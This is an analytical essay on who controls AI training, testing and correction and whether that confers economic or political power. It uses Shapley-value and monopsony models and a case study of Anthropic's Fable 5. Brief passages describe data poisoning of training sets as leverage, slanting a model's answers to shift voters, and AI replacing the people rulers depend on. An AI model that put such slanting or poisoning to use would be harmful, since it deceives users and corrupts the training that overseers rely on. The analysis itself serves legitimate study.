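# Who controls AI training, evaluation and correction, and whether that control confers economic or political power

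## What the work consists of, who does it, and what would count as power

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model produces the outputs its developer wants. The companies that train the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called laboratories. Software makes the adjustments, but it relies heavily on people, who write examples, mark answers, look for dangerous behaviour and decide what to change when they find it. These people work for many different employers, on very different terms. Whether any of them gains economic or political power from this work is hard to settle, because the people who do it often don't decide how it should be done.

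### From raw text to a working assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it. Human labour is concentrated in data cleaning and post-training. Pre-training mostly uses compute (specialised chips and their running time), and it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

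Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic published a long account of how it tested the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and a successor, version 5.1, in September. It also released the same underlying model to a small group of vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. People choose the sources and design the filters. Website owners can also signal that Anthropic's crawler should stay out, which gives them a small say over what the data includes.

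Pre-training produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but follows requests badly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. An early step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the form of a good reply from sample questions paired with good answers. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a book on post-training, explains that this step comes early because later methods reward good attempts, so they work only if the model already makes some.

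Ratings come next in the classic recipe. Nieman Lab described how Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, did this work for Outlier, a platform owned by the data supplier Scale AI. She reviewed real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and scored the replies against a marking guide. Such ratings can be used to test or train a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training steps. The model writes several answers to a question, people rank them, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. The first model is then trained using those predictions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A rater's opinion therefore affects the finished product only through the reward model, which combines it with other raters' opinions.

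A program can grade some kinds of work. Code passes or fails its tests, so a model can practise on thousands of problems while people write only the problems and the tests. *What Broke & Why* notes that laboratories often skip preference ratings for this kind of training. Financial analysis and legal advice have no such test. *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article by The Verge and New York Magazine, reported that AI companies have responded by paying professionals a total of billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field must contain.

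### How a lawyer's checklist becomes a training signal

Suppose a data supplier, a company that recruits professionals and sells their work to AI laboratories, hires a tenancy lawyer. She writes a question about a tenant who moves out after six years and wants the deposit back, but the landlord has kept all of it to pay for repainting. She then writes her own answer, breaks it into criteria that anyone can mark true or false, and gives each criterion a weight.

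Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, had legal experts in China work in just this order, and paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question. At Scale AI, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals who wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, with a second expert reviewing the result. Both teams were building tests. The same kind of list works for training, though, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula:

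reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Their weights run from 1.0 for an essential point to 0.3 for an optional one, with 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Applied to two invented answers to the tenant's question, they give this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ordinary wear is usually the landlord's cost | 1.0 | met | met |
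| Tells the tenant to demand an itemised list in writing | 0.7 | met | missed |
| Mentions the small-claims court | 0.3 | missed | met |
| Avoids quoting a legal deadline before asking where the tenant lives | 0.9 | met | missed |
| **Reward** | | 2.6 ÷ 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.3 ÷ 2.9 = 0.45 |

In Gunjal and colleagues' training loop, the model writes 16 answers to each question and another AI model marks them. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the first model so that answers scoring above the group's average become likelier and answers below it become rarer. If the sixteen average 0.60, the model moves towards A and away from B. Marking by program is the special case of a list with a single criterion, right or wrong. (Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write most of their criteria, working from reference answers, so the lawyer is not indispensable in every version of this.)

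The effect of expert lists can be modest. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on criteria that experts had curated, and the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The paper measured this gain on the same questions it had used to pick the best version of the model, which inflates the result. Style and format improved most.

Someone at the laboratory can change the scores by editing the list of criteria, even though the lawyer's work stays the same. If that person deletes the last criterion, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.65. If they also swap the weights of the itemised list and the small-claims court, B beats A by 0.85 to 0.65, and training then favours the answer with the invented deadline.

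### Testing, release and repair

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house. It also hired crowd workers through data platforms to evaluate safety, do adversarial testing and choose between answers. It brought in outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Some tests needed rare expertise. In one, seven chemists with doctorates tried to plan a novel chemical agent with the model's help, while three others tried with only the internet. Specialists at Anthropic wrote up what the tests showed about the gravest risks, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination, drawing partly on outside testers' findings.

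Correction means repairing behaviour that someone has found faulty. A developer can do this by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, or by retraining the model, which takes more resources. When Anthropic's tests showed that a new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company dealt with most of the problem by editing the system prompt and left retraining to future releases.

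Two more changes followed within days of release. Fable 5 had shipped with a hidden safeguard that weakened its help with building rival frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison objected to it on his blog, then reported that Anthropic had backed down after widespread anger among researchers (Willison 2026). By 11 June the safeguard was visible and passed such requests to an older model. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models. Bike4Mind, which keeps an archived copy of the system card, says the suspension followed a US government export-control directive. Access returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026).

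### Five groups, and four kinds of hold on a model

Control over an AI model is the right or practical ability to decide how it is trained, tested, changed or released. People who write the checklists, run the tests or make the repairs do not automatically have it. Control belongs to those who direct this work, own the model or hold a veto. Directing the work means deciding what counts as good, which includes setting the instructions and weights and choosing which test results matter. Owners have the right to sell the model, license it or withhold it. Someone with a veto can stop a release or a change but cannot choose what happens instead.

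A laboratory's owners and board appoint its executives and, through the company, own the model. Laboratory staff direct most of the process day to day, within whatever limits those executives set.

Data suppliers and their data workers form one group in the production chain, but their interests differ. Suppliers bargain with laboratories, while workers bargain with suppliers, if they bargain at all. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, finds part-time contract work for tens of thousands of professionals, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). One of its contractors, whom *You Could Be Next* calls Katya, wrote sample questions, ideal answers and checklists without learning whose model she was training; her managers referred only to "the client". Communications Workers of America's *Ghost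 Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews with US data workers, found similar layers of contractors between workers and laboratories, and found that workers had little control over their work. This fits the wider research reviewed in *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026), in which small groups of researchers and practitioners write the categories and instructions that annotators apply. The line between data workers and laboratory staff is not always clear. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who corrected speech transcriptions for the chatbot Grok at xAI, the laboratory that makes it.

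Outside evaluators do some of the testing and direct parts of it, though a laboratory can usually decide whether to give them access. The British government tests models through its institute, and the US government showed in June that it could take a model off the market three days after launch.

### What would count as power

Economic power is the ability to get better prices, pay or terms than one would if easily replaced. Political power is the ability to change public decisions or citizens' beliefs despite resistance. The test for both is whether the holder could get terms or outcomes that others would otherwise have refused.

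Being useful is not enough to count as power. If the tenancy lawyer asks for double her fee and the supplier calls the next lawyer on its list, she has no economic power, however much the model learns from her. She has some if only a handful of people could write that checklist and the supplier has to pay what she asks. A high fee alone doesn't show power, since she might earn as much in ordinary practice. The fee has to be compared with her outside option, which is what she would get if the bargain failed. Similarly, a laboratory that lobbies for a law most legislators already wanted has shown very little political power.

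Of the events of June 2026, the suspension clearly meets the test, because no company would choose to withdraw its best product in its first week on sale. The hidden safeguard is a less clear case. Anthropic would probably have kept it if nobody had complained, so the critics did change the outcome, but they could not compel the company or count on the same result next time. Power can also work unseen, because a laboratory that expects a veto may never propose what a regulator would have blocked.

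Concentration is different from power, though people often confuse the two. It describes how far a few holders account for all of something, such as sales, chips or votes on a board. The standard measure for markets, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Ten firms with 10 per cent each give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Four equal firms give 2,500, but if one has 70 per cent and the others 10 each, the figure is 5,200, because squaring makes large shares count for more. The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. Far more people can rate a chatbot's tone than can judge a virology protocol, so counting both groups as one market can hide concentration in the smaller one. Buyers can be concentrated too, and economists call it monopsony when one or a few of them can hold down what they pay. A high index makes power more likely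 but doesn't prove it, since a dominant seller still has to keep its prices low if its customers could easily do the job themselves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which conditions must hold for a position to bring power, but not whether they do. Company and market records establish who owns what, who may appoint whom and how large each firm's share is. They provide the least information about the work itself. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies share similarly little about most advanced models. Surveys and interviews cover some of what the records omit, such as whether workers can refuse a task or question an instruction, but they cannot show what a laboratory would have paid if those workers had left.

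Observing how AI models are tested shows who gets access and who may publish, but it seldom shows what a laboratory would have done without the test. Controlled experiments can establish that a trainer could shift a model or an opinion, because researchers can change the training material, or show people a slanted model, and measure the effect. Whether any real trainer has the opportunity depends on contracts and supervision. Records of political spending show effort, but the spender often loses. Disputes come closest to a direct test of power, because two parties want different things and one of them gets its way. But they are an unrepresentative sample, since the public mostly hears of disputes in which somebody thought resistance was worth the trouble.

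## Economic theory: when essential work brings bargaining power

The tenancy lawyer has no economic power as long as the supplier can easily replace her. But if every lawyer refused to write checklists, the model's advice on tenancy law would get worse. A profession can therefore be indispensable to AI training even though each of its members has little bargaining power. Simple game theory can quantify the difference between the profession's bargaining power and that of a single member.

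### Nine trainers and one laboratory

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several parties produce together. Suppose the parties join one at a time, and each receives the value it adds to what those already present could produce. A party's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining. Real bargains also depend on patience, information and nerve, so the rule is better for comparing bargaining positions than for predicting what each party will get.

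Take one laboratory and n trainers who can all do the same job. The laboratory and at least one trainer can produce a value of 1, while neither side can produce anything alone. (The figures count only gains over each party's outside option, so a trainer who gets zero still earns what she would have earned elsewhere.) The laboratory adds nothing if it enters first, because no trainer is there yet, and it adds 1 in every other case. It enters first in one out of every n + 1 orders, so:

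laboratory's share = n/(n + 1)

A trainer adds 1 only if the laboratory enters first and she comes second. The chance of that is 1/(n + 1) times 1/n, so:

each trainer's share = 1/(n(n + 1))

A lone trainer would get half. A single rival cuts her share to a sixth, and with nine trainers the laboratory gets 0.9 and each trainer about 0.011. All nine together get 0.1, even though the laboratory could produce nothing without them. Small changes to the situation move these shares a long way:

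| Situation | Laboratory side | Nine trainers together | Each trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trainers, any one is enough | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Separate trainers, the work needs all nine | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| Trainers bargain as one body | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| One body, but the laboratory can produce 0.8 alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| One body, two laboratories compete for it | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.074 |

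In the second row, each trainer has a skill that the others lack. No value is produced until the last of the ten parties joins, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets a tenth. Bargaining as one body would reduce the nine trainers' joint share from 0.9 to 0.5, although it helps people who can replace each other.

In the fourth row, united trainers get half of what they add. If the laboratory can produce s by itself, that half is (1 − s)/2. A laboratory might reach s = 0.8 by having AI models write the checklists, as Gunjal and colleagues mostly did, and united trainers would then get only 0.1. Experiments would be needed to show how close laboratories are to s = 0.8.

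If there are two laboratories, they become the interchangeable parties, and the trainers' share is n/(n + 1), or two thirds. This assumes that the work can earn its value only once, for instance because the trainers must sign exclusively with one laboratory. If each laboratory could earn 1 from the same work, the trainers could sell it twice and collect 1/2 from each.

The Shapley value, if anything, overstates the bargaining power of replaceable people. If the nine separate trainers undercut each other, pay falls until the winner earns no more than her outside option. The same would happen with only two trainers.

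### Few buyers, and partners who cannot leave

The table doesn't show how many people a laboratory chooses to hire, which is part of how monopsony works. Suppose a buyer can attract ten specialists at $50 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it must pay all of them $52. Hiring her therefore adds $72 an hour to its costs, made up of her $52 and a $2 raise for each of the other ten. If her work is worth $65 an hour, the buyer won't hire her, even though she would work for $52. If buyers competed for specialists, another buyer would hire her.

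In the standard model, a buyer of this kind pays a fraction e/(1 + e) of what the last worker's output is worth, where e is the percentage of workers who leave when pay drops by 1 per cent. If e is 9, workers get 90 per cent of that value; if e is 2, they get two thirds. A tenancy lawyer with her own clients can leave much more easily than someone whose only other offers come from suppliers serving the same laboratory. Under monopsony, a wage floor can also increase hiring rather than reduce it. With a floor of $60, the buyer in the example would hire the eleventh specialist, because she would now add only $60 to the wage bill, and the first ten would earn more as well.

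Hold-up is a different weakness that develops after two parties have started working together. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, a review of the older literature, notes that once the relationship is under way, outside markets are no longer a guide to what each party would give up. Say a data supplier spends 30 on software and recruitment that suit only one laboratory's marking system. Delivering the work will cost another 50, the laboratory values it at 100, and they agree on a price of 90. Once the supplier has spent the 30, the laboratory finds fault with the specification and reopens the deal. Only 50 is now at stake, the difference between the value and the delivery cost. An even split sets the price at 75, which leaves the supplier 5 short of its total costs. A supplier that expects this never builds the system, and the two sides lose a project that would have gained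 them 20 together.

A complete contract would prevent this, but nobody can write terms for every dispute over quality in advance. An outside team can also threaten the firm when a release is weeks away and only that team understands the tests. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that bringing the work in-house reduces the danger, because an employee is less likely than an independent contractor to hold up the firm. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* objects that he never spelled out why an employee would be less likely to do so.

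### Who owns the boat

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) explain bargaining power through ownership. They identify a firm with the assets its owners control. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the assets and the other workers, whereas a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm and lose both its workers and its assets. A laboratory that employs its testers and owns the test questions can dismiss a troublesome tester and run the same tests next week. If she works for an outside firm that owns the questions, the laboratory can drop her only by dropping the firm and losing the questions, so it has more reason to put up with her.

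Their best-known illustration involves a tycoon, a boat owner and a chef who might arrange a voyage together. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) concludes from it that inessential people should not get the power to block a venture. In an example with invented figures, dinner at sea is worth 120 to the tycoon, but the chef must first spend 50 learning to cook it. If a third person owns the boat, the Shapley rule gives each of them 40 and the chef loses 10, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the boat, only two people share the 120, so the chef gets 60 and comes out 10 ahead.

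A data supplier can be in the boat owner's position. If it does nothing except hold the only contract with the laboratory, the lawyer's share of the gain drops from a half to a third. Most suppliers also recruit people and check their work, but part of what they earn may still come from controlling access to the laboratory.

According to Hart and Holmstrom's (2002) summary of the theory, ownership should go to the people who make the most important investments in the relationship or whose skills are indispensable. This is a claim about efficiency and does not imply that those people will become the owners. *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (Holmstrom 1999) objects that the Hart-Moore model, read literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Employees of a modern firm rarely own any of the assets they work with. The theory therefore describes what a laboratory gains from owning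 its chips and its model much better than it explains how the laboratory came to own all of them.

### Expertise that stays behind

Knowledge has traditionally been the one thing that workers without assets had and an employer could not keep. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use Hart and Moore's framework to ask what happens when AI can extract that knowledge. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café, divide their gains by the Shapley value. As long as a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood exists only in her head, total surplus is higher if she also owns the café. Ownership gives her something to fall back on if talks fail, so she has more reason to learn what her customers like.

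Once headquarters can obtain that knowledge, the balance may tip. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that return, before the multiplication, that she could realise without headquarters. If she could realise a fifth alone, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent. If she could realise none of it, any gain from coordination is enough.

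Data workers do different work from café managers, but they lose exclusive control of their knowledge in the same way. The tenancy lawyer still knows tenancy law after writing her checklist, but she no longer has exclusive control of the part she wrote down. This loss can reduce pay. In the example of the nine trainers who bargain as one body, suppose the laboratory will use their expertise to produce 1 each year for five years. In the first year it can produce nothing without them, and they get 0.5. If the model has by then learned enough to produce 0.8 alone, they get 0.1 in each of the next four years, for a total of 0.9. They would have got 2.5 if they had bargained over all five years at the start, when a refusal would have left the laboratory with nothing.

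Workers are therefore best placed to bargain before the first delivery, and for technical reasons they can't easily do so later. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a support worker who replaces an AI assistant's poor reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs the correction and turns it into a model answer. It then pairs the new reply with the rejected one as training data for an adapter, a small add-on to the model, and builds the adapter into the next assistant. While the correction is an entry in a log, the company can find and delete it. After training, it can delete the whole adapter but not one worker's part in it. Methods for making a model unlearn something are hard to verify and can damage its other abilities. So if a worker threatens to withdraw her contribution after training, the company could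 hardly remove it even if it wanted to.

This has already happened to some extent in customer support. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a case in which more than 5,000 support workers were given an AI assistant that had learned from the conversations of the most successful workers. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The best workers had in effect trained their competition, but that need not have cut their pay, and the figures don't show whether it did.

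Experts who train models keep some bargaining power because their knowledge goes out of date. If a legislature rewrites the rules on deposits, for example, the tenancy lawyer becomes valuable again. Knowledge of rare cases is also hard to extract, because models learn poorly from few examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this advantage but expect it to shrink. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their chapter, Goldfarb disputes that AI will move knowledge to the centre. Headquarters also has unwritten knowledge, and AI could pass it outwards, so that the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. A lawyer who trains models on the side would then have a better practice to go back to, and so a better outside option. Goldfarb's argument depends on the technology spreading widely, and he says that developers will find it harder to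 centralise power if several models keep competing.

### How many laboratories the market can hold

The number of AI laboratories matters to the trainers who sell to them and to the public, who buy from them. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the technology favours a market with few laboratories. Laboratories incur almost all the cost of a model before it has any customers. The research group Epoch estimated that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling every year. Suppose all customers together bring in $100 billion above running costs, and a competitive model costs $20 billion to develop. Five laboratories can break even. If the development cost doubles and the market stays the same size, only two can.

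Data adds to the pressure. Large technology companies can draw on their own platforms, while other sources are closing. By 2024, 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Newcomers also have to pay researchers a premium to move, because researchers prefer to work where they'll have compute and strong colleagues. Their skills take years to acquire, and Korinek and Vipra describe the resulting salaries as exorbitant. These researchers are close to the second row of the table, while someone who rates chatbot replies for the same laboratory is close to the first. A laboratory with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster.

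However, the market may grow as fast as the costs do. Network effects are weak, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Extra data brings diminishing returns, which can favour firms that are behind, and anyone can download an open model and build on it. Laboratories can also replace scarce data with synthetic data, but generating it takes compute, which is also scarce and mostly held by the largest firms. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI was well ahead of everyone. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. One of the 16, xAI, had reached the top three of a leading ranking within 17 months of its founding.

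More recent figures also support the sceptics, at least for models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, equivalent to nearly nine firms of equal size, and 1,410 for cloud computing. Both are below 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Concentration is much higher further up the supply chain, at 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and the maximum of 10,000 for the machines that print leading-edge chips. But shares of use are an imperfect guide to the trainers' position, because a dozen companies may offer chatbots while only three or four want to hire virologists to train them.

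Concentrated suppliers recreate the hold-up problem on a larger scale. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing rival models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. Akimitsu notes that a scarce input is usually a small part of the final cost, so the danger is losing it rather than paying more for it. Small groups of rare specialists could benefit for the same reason. If their fees are trivial compared with the cost of compute and a laboratory can't find anyone else, it would rather pay them triple than delay a release.

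### Three proposals for raising the contributors' share

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) considered users whose activity produces data that technology companies take for free. They proposed treating this data at least partly as labour, which would give users a reason to supply good data and reduce the share of the gain going to dominant "data monopsonists". They argued that competition, regulation or a data labour movement would be needed to counter these companies' power. Lanier and Weyl, writing with co-authors for Brookings, also saw the idea as a source of income and meaning for people whose occupations disappear.

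One person's data adds little, which limits their bargaining power. If a million users' data earned $100 billion, and any one user's data were enough to earn it all, the formula would give each user ten cents. This example is exaggerated, because no model can learn much from one user, but something similar holds whenever thousands of users could leave without a noticeable effect. Companies already treat what data workers produce as labour and pay for it, but this alone has not made those workers harder to replace.

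In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make dropping out noticeable. They define data leverage as the power people have over a company when its technology depends on their data. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply data that misleads the system (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

Because of diminishing returns, people can change a model's performance far more by giving data to a small competitor than by going on strike and withholding it from a large company. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points each time its data grows tenfold. If 1,000 people withdraw one example each from a company that has a million, its score falls by 0.004 points. If they give the same examples to a start-up that has 1,000, its score rises by 3 points, about 700 times as much. But the start-up may still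 lack the capital to compete. A strike also makes the strikers' own service worse, and deleting data achieves little if the company keeps a model that has already learned from it, although in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced one company to delete a facial recognition model along with the photos used to develop it. Poisoning can work with very little data. In studies that Vincent and colleagues cite, corrupting 3 per cent of a training set or less was enough to change how a classifier performed. But poisoning may be illegal, and if the company finds and removes the bad data, the effect is the same as withholding it.

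*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the most ambitious of the proposals. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and the gains go to whoever has the capital to exploit it. The paper proposes that journalists, researchers and other producers pool their rights in joint ventures, which would negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. The ventures would also have to close off the ways companies can train on the material without permission.

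In the nine-trainer example, uniting raises each trainer's share from 0.011 to 0.056, but each then has an incentive to leave. If eight trainers unite and the ninth stays out, the laboratory has two sellers and needs only one of them. The laboratory gets two thirds, and the group of eight and the ninth trainer get a sixth each. The ninth trainer has tripled her share by leaving, while each of the eight is down to 0.021. Every member has the same incentive, and if they all leave, their shares fall back to 0.011. A body of this kind needs some way to keep its members from leaving, or control of something that outsiders can't supply.

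Antitrust law is another obstacle, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li regard it as perhaps the most basic one. US law allows employees' unions, but most data workers are freelancers, who have no assured protection if they agree on a price. Joint bargaining also conflicts with the law's purpose, because it raises the trainers' share only where they would otherwise compete with each other, and antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing on prices. Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask regulators to publish a safe harbour for bargaining ventures, arguing that AI companies hold far more power than the people who supply them. They also concede, in a footnote, that collective action by workers could create "labor cartel" conditions that are unhealthy for markets too.

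## Political theory: how control of models could become political power

Bargaining power determines how laboratories, suppliers and trainers divide the money from AI. Economists and political theorists have described several ways bargaining power could become political power, some of them long before chatbots existed. Each argument depends on several premises and fails if any one of them is false.

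### Wealth that protects itself

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, warns of a "Medici vicious circle", in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. The name comes from the family that ruled Florence. Applied to an AI laboratory, the argument goes:

1. A laboratory with few competitors earns unusually high profits.
2. It can turn its wealth and standing into influence over lawmakers and regulators.
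3. It has a strong reason to do so, because a hostile law would cost it more than it would cost a small firm.
4. Influence over the rules helps it keep competitors out, which keeps its profits high.

One of Zingales's examples is the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a rival, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the Treasury renewed the monopoly, which lasted 233 years with the help of more lobbying and bribes.

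When profit buys political influence that protects more profit, the cycle doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose a laboratory makes $10 billion a year in profit, and each dollar buys enough influence to protect another 30 cents. The first round adds $3 billion, the next adds $0.9 billion, and the total settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about $14.3 billion. For the total to keep growing until something outside the cycle intervened, each dollar would have to protect at least one more dollar.

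The premise about high profits is doubtful for AI laboratories at present, because use of frontier models is split among about a dozen providers. But Zingales also counts other kinds of concentration. A town's main employer, for example, has political influence even if it sells its products in a competitive market.

The premise about influence is the one to test, but lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence. Google had revenues of $80 billion in 2014 and spent $16 million on lobbying, or 2 cents in every $100. Zingales suggests that companies may need to spend little because the opposing public is badly organised. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry later, especially when the company looks likely to survive and few other employers want the same expertise. He therefore recommends looking at what companies obtain. In one study he cites, regulators were 44.7 per cent less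 likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Those banks may have differed in other ways, so a better test would follow similar firms before and after one of them gained influence.

The best reply to this argument is that the state is stronger, because it has courts, police and the power to make law, and a laboratory has none of these. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking de facto control of companies. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market despite the company's wealth.

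Companies may do better in slow disputes over the details of regulation than in a quick confrontation with the executive like that one. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to let large investors nominate candidates to company boards. A business group sued and won because the regulator had not done a cost-benefit analysis. The regulator could have done one and tried again, but it withdrew the rule. Zingales doesn't want the state to win every time, either, because a state that is too strong can seize what firms have built.

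### Dependence as leverage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how a large country could gain a hold over smaller ones simply by trading with them. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. (The Herfindahl-Hirschman index carries his name because, as Akimitsu notes, he introduced the sum of squared shares that year.) The same reasoning can apply to an AI model:

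1. Governments and companies come to rely on the model for work they cannot stop doing.
2. Losing the supplier would hurt them much more than losing them would hurt the supplier.
3. The supplier, or a state with authority over it, can credibly threaten to cut them off.
4. To avoid this, they give way on matters that have nothing to do with the price of the service.

Suppose a tax office would lose $100 million if it had to change models in a hurry, while the laboratory supplying its model would lose $5 million in fees. If the laboratory threatened to withdraw the service, the office would rather accept any demand that cost it less than $100 million. The laboratory could afford to carry out the threat over anything worth more than $5 million to it. It could therefore make a very large demand, which could concern a regulation as easily as a fee.

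*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a form of power that a provider can exercise without making threats. Through its terms of service, the provider decides what research a model may be used for, or when customers lose their accounts, and customers can't negotiate those terms. Marciniak calls this "private governance" and thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal.

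The best reply is that customers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the tax office keeps one ready and could switch for $8 million, it would refuse any demand that costs more than that, so the laboratory would gain little by threatening it. But an available substitute may still be hard to use. Marciniak points out that customers adapt their data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider. An open model also needs chips to run on, and products that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud company.

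Going by Akimitsu's figures, the greatest leverage of this kind seems to lie further up the supply chain. Three companies supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one country produces almost all the world's gallium. Antitrust authorities can't do much about a foreign state's control of a mineral, so governments use export controls and subsidies instead. The power to cut others off may therefore belong to states more than to laboratories. Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, counts America's lead in high technology among President Trump's sources of leverage over other countries. He also describes countries stockpiling rare earths and trying to make their own semiconductors so that others have less leverage over them.

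Hirschman criticised his own theory on similar grounds in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), arguing that the weaker partner is usually more attentive to the relationship than the stronger one and has more reason to find a way out. A laboratory with thousands of customers may not notice that one of them is preparing to leave.

Customers' records from the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable could show how quickly they moved to another model, how much the switch cost them and which tasks stopped. It is harder to establish whether a customer has made a political concession to keep its service, because neither side has much reason to publicise it.

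### Shaping what people read and believe

Zingales observes that political power in a democracy rests on broad social consensus, which the media help to form. Advertisers, owners and governments have all tried to influence the media for this reason. People now put to chatbots many of the questions they once took to newspapers, search engines or friends, which suggests another argument:

1. A large share of citizens get information and advice from a few models.
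2. Whoever directs the training of those models can give their answers a consistent slant.
3. The slant changes what users believe, and the change lasts.
4. Enough users change their minds to alter an election or a public decision.

A person who rates answers for a data supplier has little of this power, because her opinion is one of many. The person who writes her instructions has much more, and so does an executive who can order a change to the system prompt.

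A model's influence on voters may not have to be obvious to affect an election. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that models already guide what people create with them by suggesting phrases and influencing aesthetic choices. If 30 per cent of voters used the same slanted model and it moved 2 per cent of them from one party to the other, 0.6 per cent of the electorate would switch and the margin would change by 1.2 percentage points. That would decide a close election but would not change the result of most others.

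Competition between laboratories weakens this argument considerably. If four models slant in different directions, their effects partly cancel out, and users who notice a slant can switch. But competition is less of a safeguard if the models share a slant. Kulveit and colleagues discuss "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta. The harm was small, but a pattern had spread between competitors. Microsoft had not chosen that pattern, so the case also shows that a company can influence models without controlling how.

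Researchers can use controlled experiments to test whether a trainer can slant a model and whether the slant changes people's opinions, and usage surveys to measure how many people rely on each model. It is much harder to test whether changed opinions change a public decision, because researchers cannot repeat an election with a different chatbot and compare the results.

### Rulers who no longer need people

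In all the arguments so far, rulers and companies still have to persuade or pressure people. A more radical argument says that they may one day be able to do without most of them:

1. Rulers heed ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI systems become able to do most of this work, and rulers adopt them for it.
3. Strikes, tax revolts and refused orders then cost rulers very little.
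4. Elections and courts cannot protect people for long once rulers no longer need them.

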